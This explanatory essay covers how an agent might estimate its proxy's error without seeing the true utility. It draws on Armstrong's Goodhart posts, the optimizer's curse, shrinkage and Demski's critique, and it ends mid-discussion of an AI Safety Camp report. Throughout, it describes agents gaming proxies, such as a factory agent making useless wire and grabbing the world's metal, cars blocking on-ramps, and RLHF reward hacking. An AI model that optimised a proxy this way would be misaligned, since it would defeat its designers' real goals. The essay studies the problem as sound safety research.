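# Estimating a proxy's error without access to the true utility

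## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An agent that acts on someone's behalf usually works from a proxy, a quantity it can compute that stands in for what its designer wants. Exam scores stand in for learning, and a score from a model trained on human ratings stands in for the quality of a chatbot's answers. A proxy and the target it stands in for nearly always differ somewhere. If nobody can observe the target directly, it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the difference.

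### A factory, its proxy and the error

Armstrong (2019), in the short forum post *All I know is Goodhart*, gives the example of a factory whose owner wants nails. The agent running the factory is instructed instead to produce as many straight pieces of metal as possible, because straight pieces are easy to count. Factories are a common illustration of this problem, and *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on the theory of AI alignment, uses a story about a Soviet one in the same way.

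The true utility, U, is the function that scores outcomes as the designer wants them scored. Here it is the number of real nails, which the agent cannot observe. The proxy, V, is the number of straight pieces, which the agent can compute. The error, e = V − U, is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true utility. As an invented example, if an ordinary day yields 1,000 straight pieces and 950 of them are nails, e is 50. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, and the outcomes it leads to give it its own U, V and e. The reference policy is a known baseline for measuring departures, and here it can be the way the staff ran the machines before the agent arrived.

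Now suppose the agent notices that cut wire is straight. It switches to making 5,000 lengths of wire a day and no nails, so V rises fivefold, U falls to zero and e goes from 50 to 5,000. In Armstrong's version, the agent goes on to gain control over more and more of the world's metal, and V keeps rising while U collapses. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control.

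Subtracting U from V makes sense only on a fixed scale. Multiplying V by ten changes e, even though the agent still ranks every policy the same way. Armstrong therefore treats U and V as functions from world histories to numbers, not just as rankings. One reader of the post objected that there may be no way to compare U with V at all. If U is one person's sense of beauty, the reader argued, we can access it only through further measurements, such as asking that person about a finite set of objects. We can still define e, but the objection means that a number for e is only as good as the choice of units behind it, and that "checking against the true utility" often means checking against a better proxy.

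Notation varies in this literature. Armstrong writes W for U − V, which is −e. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use U for the proxy, V for the true utility, and X for the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as true minus proxy, which also has the opposite sign to e. The formulas below use the notation from the factory example, where U is the true utility, V is the proxy, and a positive e means that the proxy overstates the true utility.

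### The question as a reader put it in 2019

In his post, Armstrong assumes that the agent has a probability distribution over possible errors, and asks how it should act given that distribution. The commenter Isnasene, in a comment collected in the Alignment Forum's *All of Isnasene's Comments + Replies*, asked how an AI that knows only the proxy could even begin to estimate the distribution. Wouldn't the AI need some deeper knowledge of the true utility that is not already part of the proxy?

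The difficulty is that the proxy's error is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the available data determine it, so that no two values of it predict the same data. The agent in the factory can compute V for every policy it considers, but subtracting any error function from V gives a candidate for U that fits everything the agent has seen. For example, a day's count of 5,000 straight pieces is compatible with 5,000 nails and with none. More counting does not help, because each new count is only another value of V.

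To get round this, Isnasene considered having the agent build a cruder proxy for its own proxy, optimise the cruder one, and record how far V falls behind. In the factory, the agent might maximise the total weight of metal shipped and record the number of straight pieces. It can run this experiment because it can compute both quantities, but the result only describes how weight relates to the number of straight pieces. To use the result as an estimate of e, the agent must assume that straight pieces fail to track nails in the same way that weight fails to track straight pieces. The experiment can't test that assumption, and Isnasene thought that such assumptions about the true utility would probably be unjustified.

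There was also a practical worry that, even if the agent should maximise V plus a correction, the programmer has to compute the correction. Leaving that to the AI only raises the first question again.

Armstrong was replying to a different line of the comment, but his reply is relevant here. He wrote that maximising a proxy does damage when the true utility is the kind of thing humans typically care about, but not for utility functions in general, and added "that's the extra info we have". So the agent does need knowledge from outside the proxy, and Armstrong thinks designers have some. Without it, an agent has no reason to hold back. The post shows that an agent that thinks errors in either direction are equally likely will simply maximise V.

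### Average, selected and worst-case error

"How large is the error?" can mean several things, and an agent might have a good answer to one version and none to another.

It might want the average error over ordinary actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment this way, as the absolute value of V − U averaged over the situations and actions that a policy visits. The average therefore depends on the policy, and one taken over past behaviour may not hold when the policy changes. The same factory proxy is off by 50 a day under the staff's old policy and by 5,000 under the wire policy.

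Or it might want the error at the one action it is about to choose. This is the figure that matters for a decision, and it is not the average, even when the agent chooses among perfectly ordinary actions. Suppose the factory now makes nothing but nails, and the agent must pick one of four weekly schedules. It cannot see true output, so it estimates the output of each schedule from a small sample. Each estimate is too high by 4 (thousand nails) or too low by 4, with equal probability and independently of the others. The errors average zero. One possible week looks like this:

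| Schedule | True utility U | Error e | Proxy V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +4 | 14 |
| B | 11 | −4 | 7 |
| C | 12 | +4 | 16 |
| D | 13 | −4 | 9 |

The agent picks C, expects 16 and gets 12. The four errors in the table sum to zero, and the error at the selected schedule is +4.

An overestimate like this is likely. The true values lie within 3 of each other, while each estimate is off by 4 in one direction or the other, so every overestimated schedule scores higher than every underestimated one. The agent selects an underestimated schedule only when all four estimates are low, which happens one time in sixteen. The expected error at the selected schedule is therefore (15/16 × 4) − (1/16 × 4) = 3.5, although the expected error of each individual schedule is zero. Choosing by the proxy still helps, since the selected schedule yields about 12.3 on average, against 11.5 for a schedule picked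 at random, but that yield is much lower than its score. An agent can correct for the effect if it has a prior, a probability distribution over true values and errors held before it sees the scores.

Finally, the agent might settle for an upper bound, a number c such that V and U never differ by more than c. If the agent chooses the policy with the highest V, that policy's true utility is at least its proxy score minus c. Its proxy score is at least as high as that of the policy with the highest U, which is at least that policy's true utility minus c. So the agent loses at most 2c compared with the best it could have done, however hard it optimises.

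A c that is both true and small is hard to find. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that earlier work on robust decision-making assumed a constant bound. They argue that this assumption fails in many realistic cases because the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. In a traffic simulation they study, the designer wants short commutes, and the proxy is average vehicle speed. An agent that controls a few autonomous cars can raise average speed by blocking the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Any bound on the error that held for this policy would be too large to be useful.

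### Errors inside and outside the range already seen

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation breaks the relationship between a proxy and its goal.

- In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so that selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as with the four schedules.
- In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register and its readings stop predicting damage.
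- In the causal variant, the act of intervening changes the relationship, as when someone sites windmills by a model of wind speed and the windmills themselves slow the wind.
- In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

Only the regressional variant concerns error within the range already seen. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is the most tractable variant, because a sample of ordinary cases with known true values would show how noisy the proxy is. Such a sample is of little use for estimating error in the extremal variant, which their paper compares to prediction outside the sample. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same pattern in language model training, where a high proxy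 score goes with real quality early on, but later the model reaches unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

The causal and adversarial variants also lie beyond past data, but this is harder to see because the proxy may take a familiar value. The records can still mislead because they date from before anyone intervened or had a reason to cheat. A thousand dead cobras, for example, meant something different once there was a bounty. The wire policy is another such case. The staff's records would show that 95 per cent of straight pieces are nails, but that would be wrong on the days that matter.

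### Measuring distance from a reference policy

If a proxy's errors are worst on unfamiliar behavior, it helps to measure how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy. Two common measures both start from the probability that the new policy takes an action divided by the probability that the reference policy takes it. A ratio of 1 means that both policies take the action equally often, and a ratio of 10,000 means that the new policy takes it 10,000 times as often.

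Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the actions of the new policy. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Both are zero when the policies are identical, and both are infinite if the new policy does something the reference policy never does. They differ in how heavily they penalize actions that the reference policy takes very rarely. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the KL penalty grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with that logarithm.

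Chi-squared divergence can grow much faster than KL divergence when a new policy takes a rare action more often. If a reference policy chooses each of two ordinary actions half the time, and a new policy shifts the balance to 60–40, the KL divergence is about 0.02 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.04. If the reference policy instead cuts wire once in a million decisions, and the new policy cuts wire once in a hundred, the KL divergence is about 0.08, four times as large as in the first case. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, or 2,500 times as large.

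KL divergence is the standard choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. Developers start from a base model, fit a reward model to human judgements so that it can score outputs, and then train the chatbot to score highly while penalising its KL divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues explain that the penalty is mainly meant to keep the chatbot's outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, in the hope that the reward model's errors are small there. For policies that act over many steps, the ratio can compare either the actions chosen in each situation or the situations that the policies end up in. The choice matters because a slight change in the actions can produce a large change in the situations.

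An agent can compute or approximate either distance without knowing anything about U. But neither formula gives the rate at which the error grows with distance. That rate has to come from an assumption, and every other method of estimating e from V needs an assumption too. The questions for each proposal are therefore what it assumes, what estimate or bound on the error follows, and whether an agent that sees only the proxy could discover that the assumption is false.

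## An agent told only that its proxy is wrong

Suppose an agent knows only that its proxy is probably wrong somewhere, but not where or in which direction. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong works out what the agent should do, and then what changes when its designer tells it one more fact.

### Errors that cancel

The agent knows its proxy V and has a prior over error functions, each of which gives an error for every policy. Armstrong assumes that the prior is symmetric, so any error function e is as likely as −e. If e is the right error function, the true utility is U = V − e. If −e is right, it is V + e, which equals 2V − U.

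In the nail factory, the mirror utility 2V − U is twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of real nails. An ordinary day of 1,000 pieces and 950 nails scores 1,050, and a day of 5,000 lengths of wire and no nails scores 10,000. Maximizing this utility would be an odd goal, but a symmetric prior assigns it the same probability as the goal of making real nails.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected true utility, which is V minus the expected error. Each possible error e is offset by an equally likely error −e, so the expected error is zero for every policy and the agent maximises V. This holds however large the errors might be, so an agent that thinks its proxy could be off by five million in either direction behaves just like one that trusts it completely.

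### One added fact

People who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean more than that a proxy differs from its target. They also mean that pushing the proxy hard enough does damage. Armstrong expresses this as a comparison between two policies: the true utility is higher under some default policy than under the policy that maximises V. The default serves as the reference policy here. Writing "max" for the V-maximising policy, the fact is

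U(default) > U(max).

Substituting V − e for U on both sides gives

V(default) − e(default) > V(max) − e(max),

and rearranging gives

e(max) − e(default) > V(max) − V(default).

The right-hand side is the gain in the proxy, which can't be negative because no policy has a higher V than max. So the error has to grow by more than the proxy does. In the factory, the default scores 1,000 with an error of 50, and the wire policy scores 5,000. An agent that knew those figures, and knew that wire was worse than the default, could conclude that the wire policy's error is above 4,050. The actual error is 5,000. The agent gets a lower bound on the error from a statement with no number in it, but it gets no upper bound, so it can't tell how bad the policy could be.

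The fact also rules out at least half of the symmetric prior. Suppose the proxy gain is 3. Only error functions that grow by more than 3 between the default and max remain possible. Under a symmetric prior, growth above 3 is as likely as growth below −3, so these functions make up at most half of the prior. They make up less than half if the prior gives any weight to growth between −3 and 3. For example, if the growth is equally likely to be −6, −2, 2 or 6, only 6 remains possible, and the fact rules out three quarters of the prior.

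The default does better than the V-maximising policy in every surviving case, so it also does better on average. The agent will therefore never choose the V-maximising policy while the default is available.

One commenter objected that the fact restricts only expected errors, not the error functions themselves. The reply was that it restricts both. Expectations are linear in the error function, so a limit on expected errors also divides the space of error functions in two along a flat boundary.

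Armstrong points out that the restriction on what U could be gets tighter as the agent grows more capable. A stronger agent can push V higher, which increases the proxy gain, and the larger that gain is, the fewer error functions grow by more than it. He suggests that a weaker agent might get the same benefit if its designer defined max as a "miraculous" policy, under which everything goes unexpectedly well for the agent.

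This depends on the designer still being right about the stronger agent, whose best policy may be one nobody has considered. It also depends on a prior that allows for large enough errors. If the agent believes that no error can exceed 4, and it finds a policy that beats an error-free default by 5 on the proxy, it will be certain that the policy is better than the default and would have to treat the designer's statement as impossible.

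### An example with three policies

A small invented example shows how much the fact helps. The default has V = 0 and no error. Policy B has V = 2 and policy C has V = 3. Their errors are independent, and each is +4 or −4 with equal probability, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Error of B | Error of C | True utility of B | True utility of C | Is C worse than the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
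| −4 | −4 | 6 | 7 | No |
| +4 | −4 | −2 | 7 | No |
| −4 | +4 | 6 | −1 | Yes |
| +4 | +4 | −2 | −1 | Yes |

At first, the agent expects 0 from the default, 2 from B and 3 from C, so it picks C. The designer then tells it that maximising V is worse than the default. This rules out all but the last two rows, and in both C is worth −1. Exactly half of the prior is removed, because an error of 4 in either direction is larger than the gain of 3. The agent now picks B, which it still expects to be worth 2.

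This is an improvement, since the agent has moved from a policy worth −1 to one worth 2 on average. But B's true value is still equally likely to be −2 or 6, so half the time the agent ends up with a policy worse than both the default and the one the designer warned it about.

A commenter on the post had foreseen this. Learning that V is wrong about one policy helps the agent judge another only to the extent that their errors are related, and if U could be any function, they need not be. The agent will then find a very different policy that also scores high on V for bad reasons, and the warning about the first policy won't count against it. For example, if a factory had a thousand ways of making useless straight metal, the agent would rule out wire and then choose another.

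The example also shows roughly how correlated the errors must be before a warning about C makes the agent fall back on the default. Suppose that, when C's error is +4, B's error is +4 with probability q. The expected value of B is then −2q + 6(1 − q), or 6 − 8q, which is negative when q is greater than 3/4. With symmetric errors like these, the correlation must be above 0.5. The agent can't measure this correlation, because it never sees an error.

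The same commenter proposed fixing this by assuming that every policy scoring too well on V is worse than the default. If "too well" means above 1, this rules out both B and C, so the agent stays with the default. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the commenter suspected that the fix might just be a complicated way of specifying a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough score instead of the highest.

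The reply in the thread conceded the point: "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, and the agent in the example receives exactly one bit, all of it about C. Armstrong never claimed that this one fact would be enough to arrive at a good U. Answering a separate objection, that we can only ever measure U imperfectly, he wrote that "we probably know quite a bit more" and that he would keep adding information.

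### Where the fact comes from

The agent can't derive the designer's warning from V, because the warning compares the true utility of two policies and V fits U and the mirror utility equally well. In the factory, wire is a very bad outcome if the designer wants nails, but a very good one if the designer wants the mirror utility.

For the same reason, the agent can't find out that a warning is mistaken. If the designer is wrong about C in the example and its true value is 7, the agent will give up C for a policy with an expected value of 2, and nothing it later sees in V will correct the mistake.

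Armstrong returned to the symmetry in a later post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*. He accepts as trivial that maximising a proxy does no better for the true utility than maximising the true utility itself. But he doesn't think it trivial that hard optimisation of the proxy eventually makes the true utility fall, because every true utility that falls has a mirror one that rises even faster than the proxy. He also gives a less contrived case, in which someone cares about average welfare and uses the proxy "do the best for the worst off". Far from ordinary conditions, the true utility can then do better than the proxy indicates. Armstrong therefore argues that expecting damage requires knowing something particular about human values.

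Several commenters thought that he had made this look more mysterious than it is. They considered the mirror utility an unfair comparison, since it contains the proxy and so is bound to move with it. One of them offered a general argument that needs no special insight into human values. Gross domestic product (GDP) and human flourishing have tended to rise together, but this may not continue in a world that a powerful optimiser has pushed far outside past experience. By default, then, the correlation should break down and flourishing should drift back towards its mean. The same presumption doesn't apply to "twice GDP minus flourishing", because that quantity includes GDP itself.

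This is a good reason to expect the link to break. Whether the break does harm depends on how the mean compares with what people have now. Isnasene, the commenter who had asked how an agent could estimate its own error, made a related point in the earlier thread: optimising a proxy is destructive when the true utility is already unusually high for the kind of universe one lives in. Nine hundred and fifty nails a day is far more than random metalworking would produce, so nearly any large change to the factory will reduce the number. But that is again knowledge of U. (Another route to harm that Isnasene described, in which the proxy and something it omits draw on the same resources, also requires knowing that the omitted thing has value.)

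### What designers know about their values

Two months after the first post, Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, set out some of the further knowledge that designers have. He starts with a case in which he argues that single-minded maximisation is right, though it looks wrong. A robot stands on a row of three squares and can move one square each turn or stay put. The designer wants it to spend turns on either the left square or the right one, but the robot doesn't know which. It puts the probability of "left" at 50.1 per cent and can't learn any more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, which seems to neglect the 49.9 per cent chance that the designer prefers the right square.

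Yet a designer who wants "right" would have agreed to this rule before knowing which side the robot would favour. If the robot commits to one side, that designer has an even chance of getting every turn, or half the turns on average. A robot that walked back and forth without stopping would be on the right square only one turn in four, because it keeps crossing the middle. The designer objects only after learning which side the probabilities favoured. The two goals are symmetric, like the errors in the first post, and here too the agent loses nothing by maximising.

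If people nevertheless recoil from such behaviour, Armstrong argues, it is because they know that their own values differ from this case in specific ways. (He takes for granted that the agent weighs every candidate for the true utility by its probability, instead of betting on the likeliest.)

Diminishing returns make the biggest difference to how the robot behaves. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. This value falls very slowly, to about 0.3 after ten turns and 0.13 after a thousand. Even so, a robot that discounts later rewards does best by returning to both squares infinitely often, whatever nonzero probabilities it started with. Armstrong thinks human values also have diminishing returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

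Even a robot that switches sides "infinitely often" may take a very long time to switch for the first time. If it gives "right" a probability of 1 per cent, a turn on the left has to lose about 99 per cent of its value before a first turn on the right looks better. With returns that fall this slowly, that takes more than 10^42 turns. If returns diminished faster, the robot would switch sooner, but someone has to tell it how fast they diminish. A commenter pointed out that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would lead to milder versions of the same failure.

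The agent's probabilities may also be biased against the true utility. Designers expect a proxy to be too simple and to leave out something important. If the agent's way of learning favours simple hypotheses, it will give the designer's real values a lower probability than they deserve. In the extreme case, the true utility is not among the candidates, and the agent cannot recover it however carefully it weighs them. According to Armstrong, giving the true utility enough probability is the most important problem to solve in this area and the hardest condition to be sure of meeting.

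Human values may also be hard to satisfy. Giving people flourishing lives takes far more effort than increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives". An agent that is unsure which of the two its designer wants will put its effort where the score rises fastest. Armstrong proposes rescaling the candidate utility functions so that an easy one can't dominate by reaching enormous values, but he admits that every standard way of rescaling introduces small distortions.

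Finally, the outcome depends on how far the candidates conflict. If an extra square is worth 0.7 a turn when the designer wants "left" and 0.5 when the designer wants "right", its expected value is 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses this compromise, which serves either designer fairly well. If the extra square is instead worth 1.5 under "left" and −0.1 under "right", its expected value is about 0.70, and the robot goes there even though this harms a designer who wants "right". A small error in the probabilities does little harm in the first case, but if the second case also includes a matching square with the payoffs reversed, the same error can determine which designer is harmed.

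Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the analysis applies only to an agent that can't learn more about the true utility. If the agent can learn more, gathering information first is almost always better than optimising the most likely candidate or the average of all the candidates. Armstrong agreed. For example, a robot that is 50.1 per cent sure of "left" and able to ask should ask before it moves.

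## An agent with a prior over true values and errors

A designer might be able to tell the agent not only that one policy is bad, but also roughly how true values and errors are distributed across actions. The agent could then calculate how much of a high score is probably error. Decision analysts worked out this calculation for a problem in their own field, where both the options and the errors are ordinary.

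### Why the highest estimate disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for its option, the recommended option will tend to do worse than its estimate, as the selected factory schedule did. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse.

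In a simple example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

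This also happens when some options are better than others. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, and that estimate is right on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least the true value of the best option, which is at least the true value of the option the analyst chose. The expected error at the chosen option therefore can't be negative, and it is positive if the analyst ever picks a worse option.

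The curse weakens when one option stands out, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they published a correction, because a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and should expect to be disappointed by 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92 per cent of the time but should still expect to overestimate the chosen option's value by 0.21, four times the original figure.

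More work brings these analysts' estimates closer to the truth, because Muehlhauser defines the "true" value of an option as what the analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. It would not improve the proxy used by the agent in the nail factory, which already counts straight pieces perfectly. But selection favours overestimates in both cases, and the same correction applies if the agent has the right prior.

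### Shrinking a score towards the prior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst starts with a prior over true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given its estimate. The analyst then chooses based on these expected values.

With normal distributions, the result is a short formula. Suppose the true utilities of the available actions have mean m and variance var(U), and the errors are independent of them, with mean zero and variance var(e). Since V = U + e, the variance of the scores is var(U) + var(e).

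The agent needs to know how much U rises, on average, when V rises by one unit. This is the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of V. Because e is independent of U, the covariance is just var(U). With normal variables, a straight line with this slope gives the exact expected value, so

E[U | V = v] = m + (v − m) × var(U) / (var(U) + var(e)).

Whatever remains of the distance between the score and the prior mean is the expected error:

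E[e | V = v] = (v − m) × var(e) / (var(U) + var(e)).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the prior mean. If true values and errors have equal variance, the agent moves each score halfway to the mean. If the options are all worth the same, as in the example with three worthless options, var(U) is zero and every estimate correctly equals the prior mean.

The second formula estimates the error at the specific action the agent is about to take, which a single warning could not do. The estimate is uncertain, since the true utility still has a variance of var(U) × var(e) / (var(U) + var(e)) around its expected value. If both variances are 1 and the prior mean is 0, a score of 4 means an expected utility of 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

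Choosing an action by the scores biases its raw score but not its revised figure. An unbiased score is right on average for a given true utility. But the agent knows the scores and not the true utility, and the revised figure is right on average for a given set of scores. Because the agent chooses by the scores alone, fixing the scores also fixes the choice, so the revised figure for the chosen action is still right on average. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of "proper conditioning". This all depends on the prior being correct, because the averages are taken over it.

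### Why the scores do not determine the correction

The formula needs var(U) and var(e) separately, and the agent can only observe their sum. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the agent has scored so many actions that it knows var(V) is 2. Here are three of the ways to split that total:

| var(U) | var(e) | var(V) | Expected U at a score of 4 | Expected e at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
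| 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

All three predict the same distribution of scores, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Scoring another million actions would let the agent estimate var(V) more precisely, but not learn how that variance is split between true values and errors. Yet the expected error in the last row is nine times as large as in the second.

The prior mean has the same problem. The average score is the average true utility plus the average error, so if the proxy overrates every action by 1, the scores are the same as if every action were truly better by 1.

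So far the agent has assumed that U and e are independent and normal and that the errors average zero. Under those assumptions, the expected utility must lie between the prior mean and the score, here between 0 and 4. The bound no longer holds if U and e can be dependent. Suppose var(U) is 1, var(e) is 5 and their covariance is −2, so errors tend to be high where true utility is low. The variance of the scores is still 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, so the scores look the same as before. But the covariance of U and V is 1 − 2 = −1, so the slope is −1/2 and a score of 4 means an expected utility of −2. The highest-scoring actions now have the lowest expected utility, as with cut wire.

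Readers of Muehlhauser's post raised versions of this difficulty. One didn't see what prior anyone should use in such a case. Another pointed out that the curse matters less when the true values vary more, which is the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

Statisticians often avoid the problem by estimating the prior from the data, which they call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler used this method and that an independent article did so a year later. The method works if the size of the errors is known. For example, if the agent knew that var(e) was 1, it could subtract 1 from the observed variance of 2 to get var(U).

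People who run many experiments are in this better position. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) puts a normal prior on the true effect in each experiment and lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments. An experiment usually measures an effect on many people, so experimenters can estimate how noisy the average is from the scatter among them. A proxy offers no such scatter, because counting the same straight pieces again gives the same number. A second proxy could help to split the variance if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but the agent has to assume that they are unrelated.

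### When the correction changes the choice

An agent with the right prior may still choose the same action it would have chosen without one. If every action has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction multiplies every score's distance from the mean by the same positive number, so the action with the highest score still has the highest expected utility. One of Muehlhauser's commenters concluded that the correction usually matters for budgeting, because it lowers what people should expect from the option they would have picked anyway.

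The choice changes when some actions have larger errors than others. If the prior mean is 0 and var(U) = 1, an action with a score of 4 and an error variance of 9 has an expected utility of 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. An action with a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected utility of 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, so the agent should take it despite its lower score.

Another commenter illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box's label gives the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labelled 50, and its dice have one side, so the label has no error. The dice for the other nine have twenty sides, and their labels range from 36 to 60. The safe choice was the box marked 50, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the others, including the tempting one marked 60.

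The boxes also have the size of their dice written on them, but an agent with a proxy gets just one score for each action and no information about which scores are unreliable. In the factory, a designer could tell the agent that errors are larger for methods the staff never used. The agent would then need a much higher count of straight pieces before it switched to wire. Knowing only the average size of the errors would not have this effect.

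### Mixtures of utility functions

A designer can give the agent a prior over whole utility functions instead of a separate prior for each action. The agent then maximises a mixture of these functions, weighted by their probabilities. Armstrong has argued for several years that this removes most of the harm from optimising a proxy, as long as the mixture includes everything the designers know and everything they are unsure about.

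*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) models such an agent. People might care about any of 1,005 variables. The agent knows that five of them matter and that 100 of the other 1,000 do too, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 for raising variables, with diminishing returns. If it maximises only the five known variables, it puts 200 into each and nothing into the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 that matter, it also puts some of the budget into the unknown ones, but almost none into a group of "stiff" variables that take 40 times as much to raise.

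Armstrong thought the designers would still object, because they believe that losing even one of the things they value could ruin the rest. So he built that belief into the utility function by defining utility as the lowest of the 105 variables that matter. With 40 stiff variables, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables. The agent is still an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and its caution comes from what the designers told it about their values. Armstrong acknowledged that listing the variables is a challenge.

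Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, had also claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours noise. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew the claim and gave several reasons for doubting Armstrong's. The least rigorous is an intuition that if optimising a nearly right utility function is dangerous, there is little reason to think that optimising an average of many such functions is safe, since the average is also only nearly right. The average might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to expect more than a difference of degree.

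His next objection is that Bayesian agents are not always calibrated. An agent's estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them by systematically moving them up or down depending on how high they are. An agent that keeps seeing its high estimates turn out too high, and corrects them, will not suffer much from the optimizer's curse. But the proof that shrinkage works averages over the prior, and if the prior is wrong, a Bayesian agent can keep making the same mistake even as it learns. Calibration also helps little with extreme scores, because the agent has seen few of them.

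An agent that sees only V is even worse off. Without some true values, it never learns how far off any estimate was, so it can't calibrate itself.

Bayesian methods often avoid the problem of a wrong prior by assuming realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Demski doubts that this assumption holds for an agent that is a small part of the world it tries to model, since the world will always be more complicated than any distribution the agent can write down. He also doubts that people have a single true utility function for the agent to include among its hypotheses.

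### How much weight the true utility needs

Demski argues that even having the true utility in the mixture is not enough, because a candidate's weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others and does not reserve a share of the resources for it. In the worst case, the true utility needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the agent considers it at all.

For example, suppose every candidate utility ranges from 0 to 1 and the true utility has a weight of 0.4. A policy that scores 0 on the true utility and 1 on all the other candidates has a mixture value of 0.6, while a policy that scores 1 on the true utility and 0 on the others has a mixture value of 0.4. The agent picks the first policy, which gives the lowest possible true utility.

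Demski points out that the outcome should be better than this in practice, because the other candidates should partly agree with the true utility. They are in the mixture because they also seemed plausible, perhaps because they fit the same human behaviour. In the example, if the second policy scores s on the other candidates instead of 0, its value is 0.4 + 0.6s, and the agent prefers it when s is above one third. But if the true utility has a weight of only 0.01, s must be above roughly 0.99. A broad mixture will contain many candidates with small weights, so the designer has to rely on close agreement between them.

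An agent unsure between two goals won't necessarily try to serve both. A commenter on the post argued that mixtures do help when designers choose a measure that correlates with their goal but doesn't cause it. If the mixture also contains a measure that does cause the goal, pursuing that one should raise both. Demski replied with the example of an agent that assigns 50 per cent probability to paperclips and 50 per cent to staples. It could look for an object that works as both, but if that object needs more than twice as much metal as either, the agent expects more value from turning all its metal into paperclips and ignoring staples. Both agreed that the outcome depends on how the candidates are related, but the commenter was more willing to assume a helpful relationship.

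Armstrong agreed with Demski that realizability is needed, but said that his own research defines human preferences as the result of a specified procedure. The right answer is then in the set of hypotheses by definition, provided that the set is large enough and the designers have fixed the assumptions for updating the estimate of people's values from observations of them. He also thought that the agent needn't foresee every future problem, and only needs a standard by which it would recognise a problem if one came up.

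He also said that the threshold of one half applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If people's values are fragile, so that losing one key variable greatly reduces utility, then even a small weight on the true utility offers protection. Suppose the true utility has a weight of 0.1 and would fall by 100 if the agent gave up some variable, while every other candidate utility would rise by 1. Giving up the variable would change expected utility by 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the agent keeps it.

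The agent again has to learn the size of that loss from its designer. The protection could also fail if a wrong candidate has equally steep losses in the opposite direction.

Demski accepted that some further assumption was necessary but was reluctant to make one about resources. He preferred to look at how the agent learns its candidates, since hypotheses that generalise from the same data should be hard to satisfy separately, though he didn't think this would quite be enough. He also suspected that a method designed to work without realizability would be more robust, partly because "humans don't really have a utility function, not exactly". Neither claimed that adding information was known to remove the problem completely.

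### An estimated prior is another proxy

The *AISC team report* (2023) studies the question with simulations and toy examples. It comes from a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups try out research projects. The report distinguishes an agent with the ideal prior, which captures everything the agent knows about how true values and errors are distributed, from an agent that has to estimate a prior. The team found that with the ideal prior, maximising expected utility is the best the agent can do, and its estimate for the chosen action is right on average.

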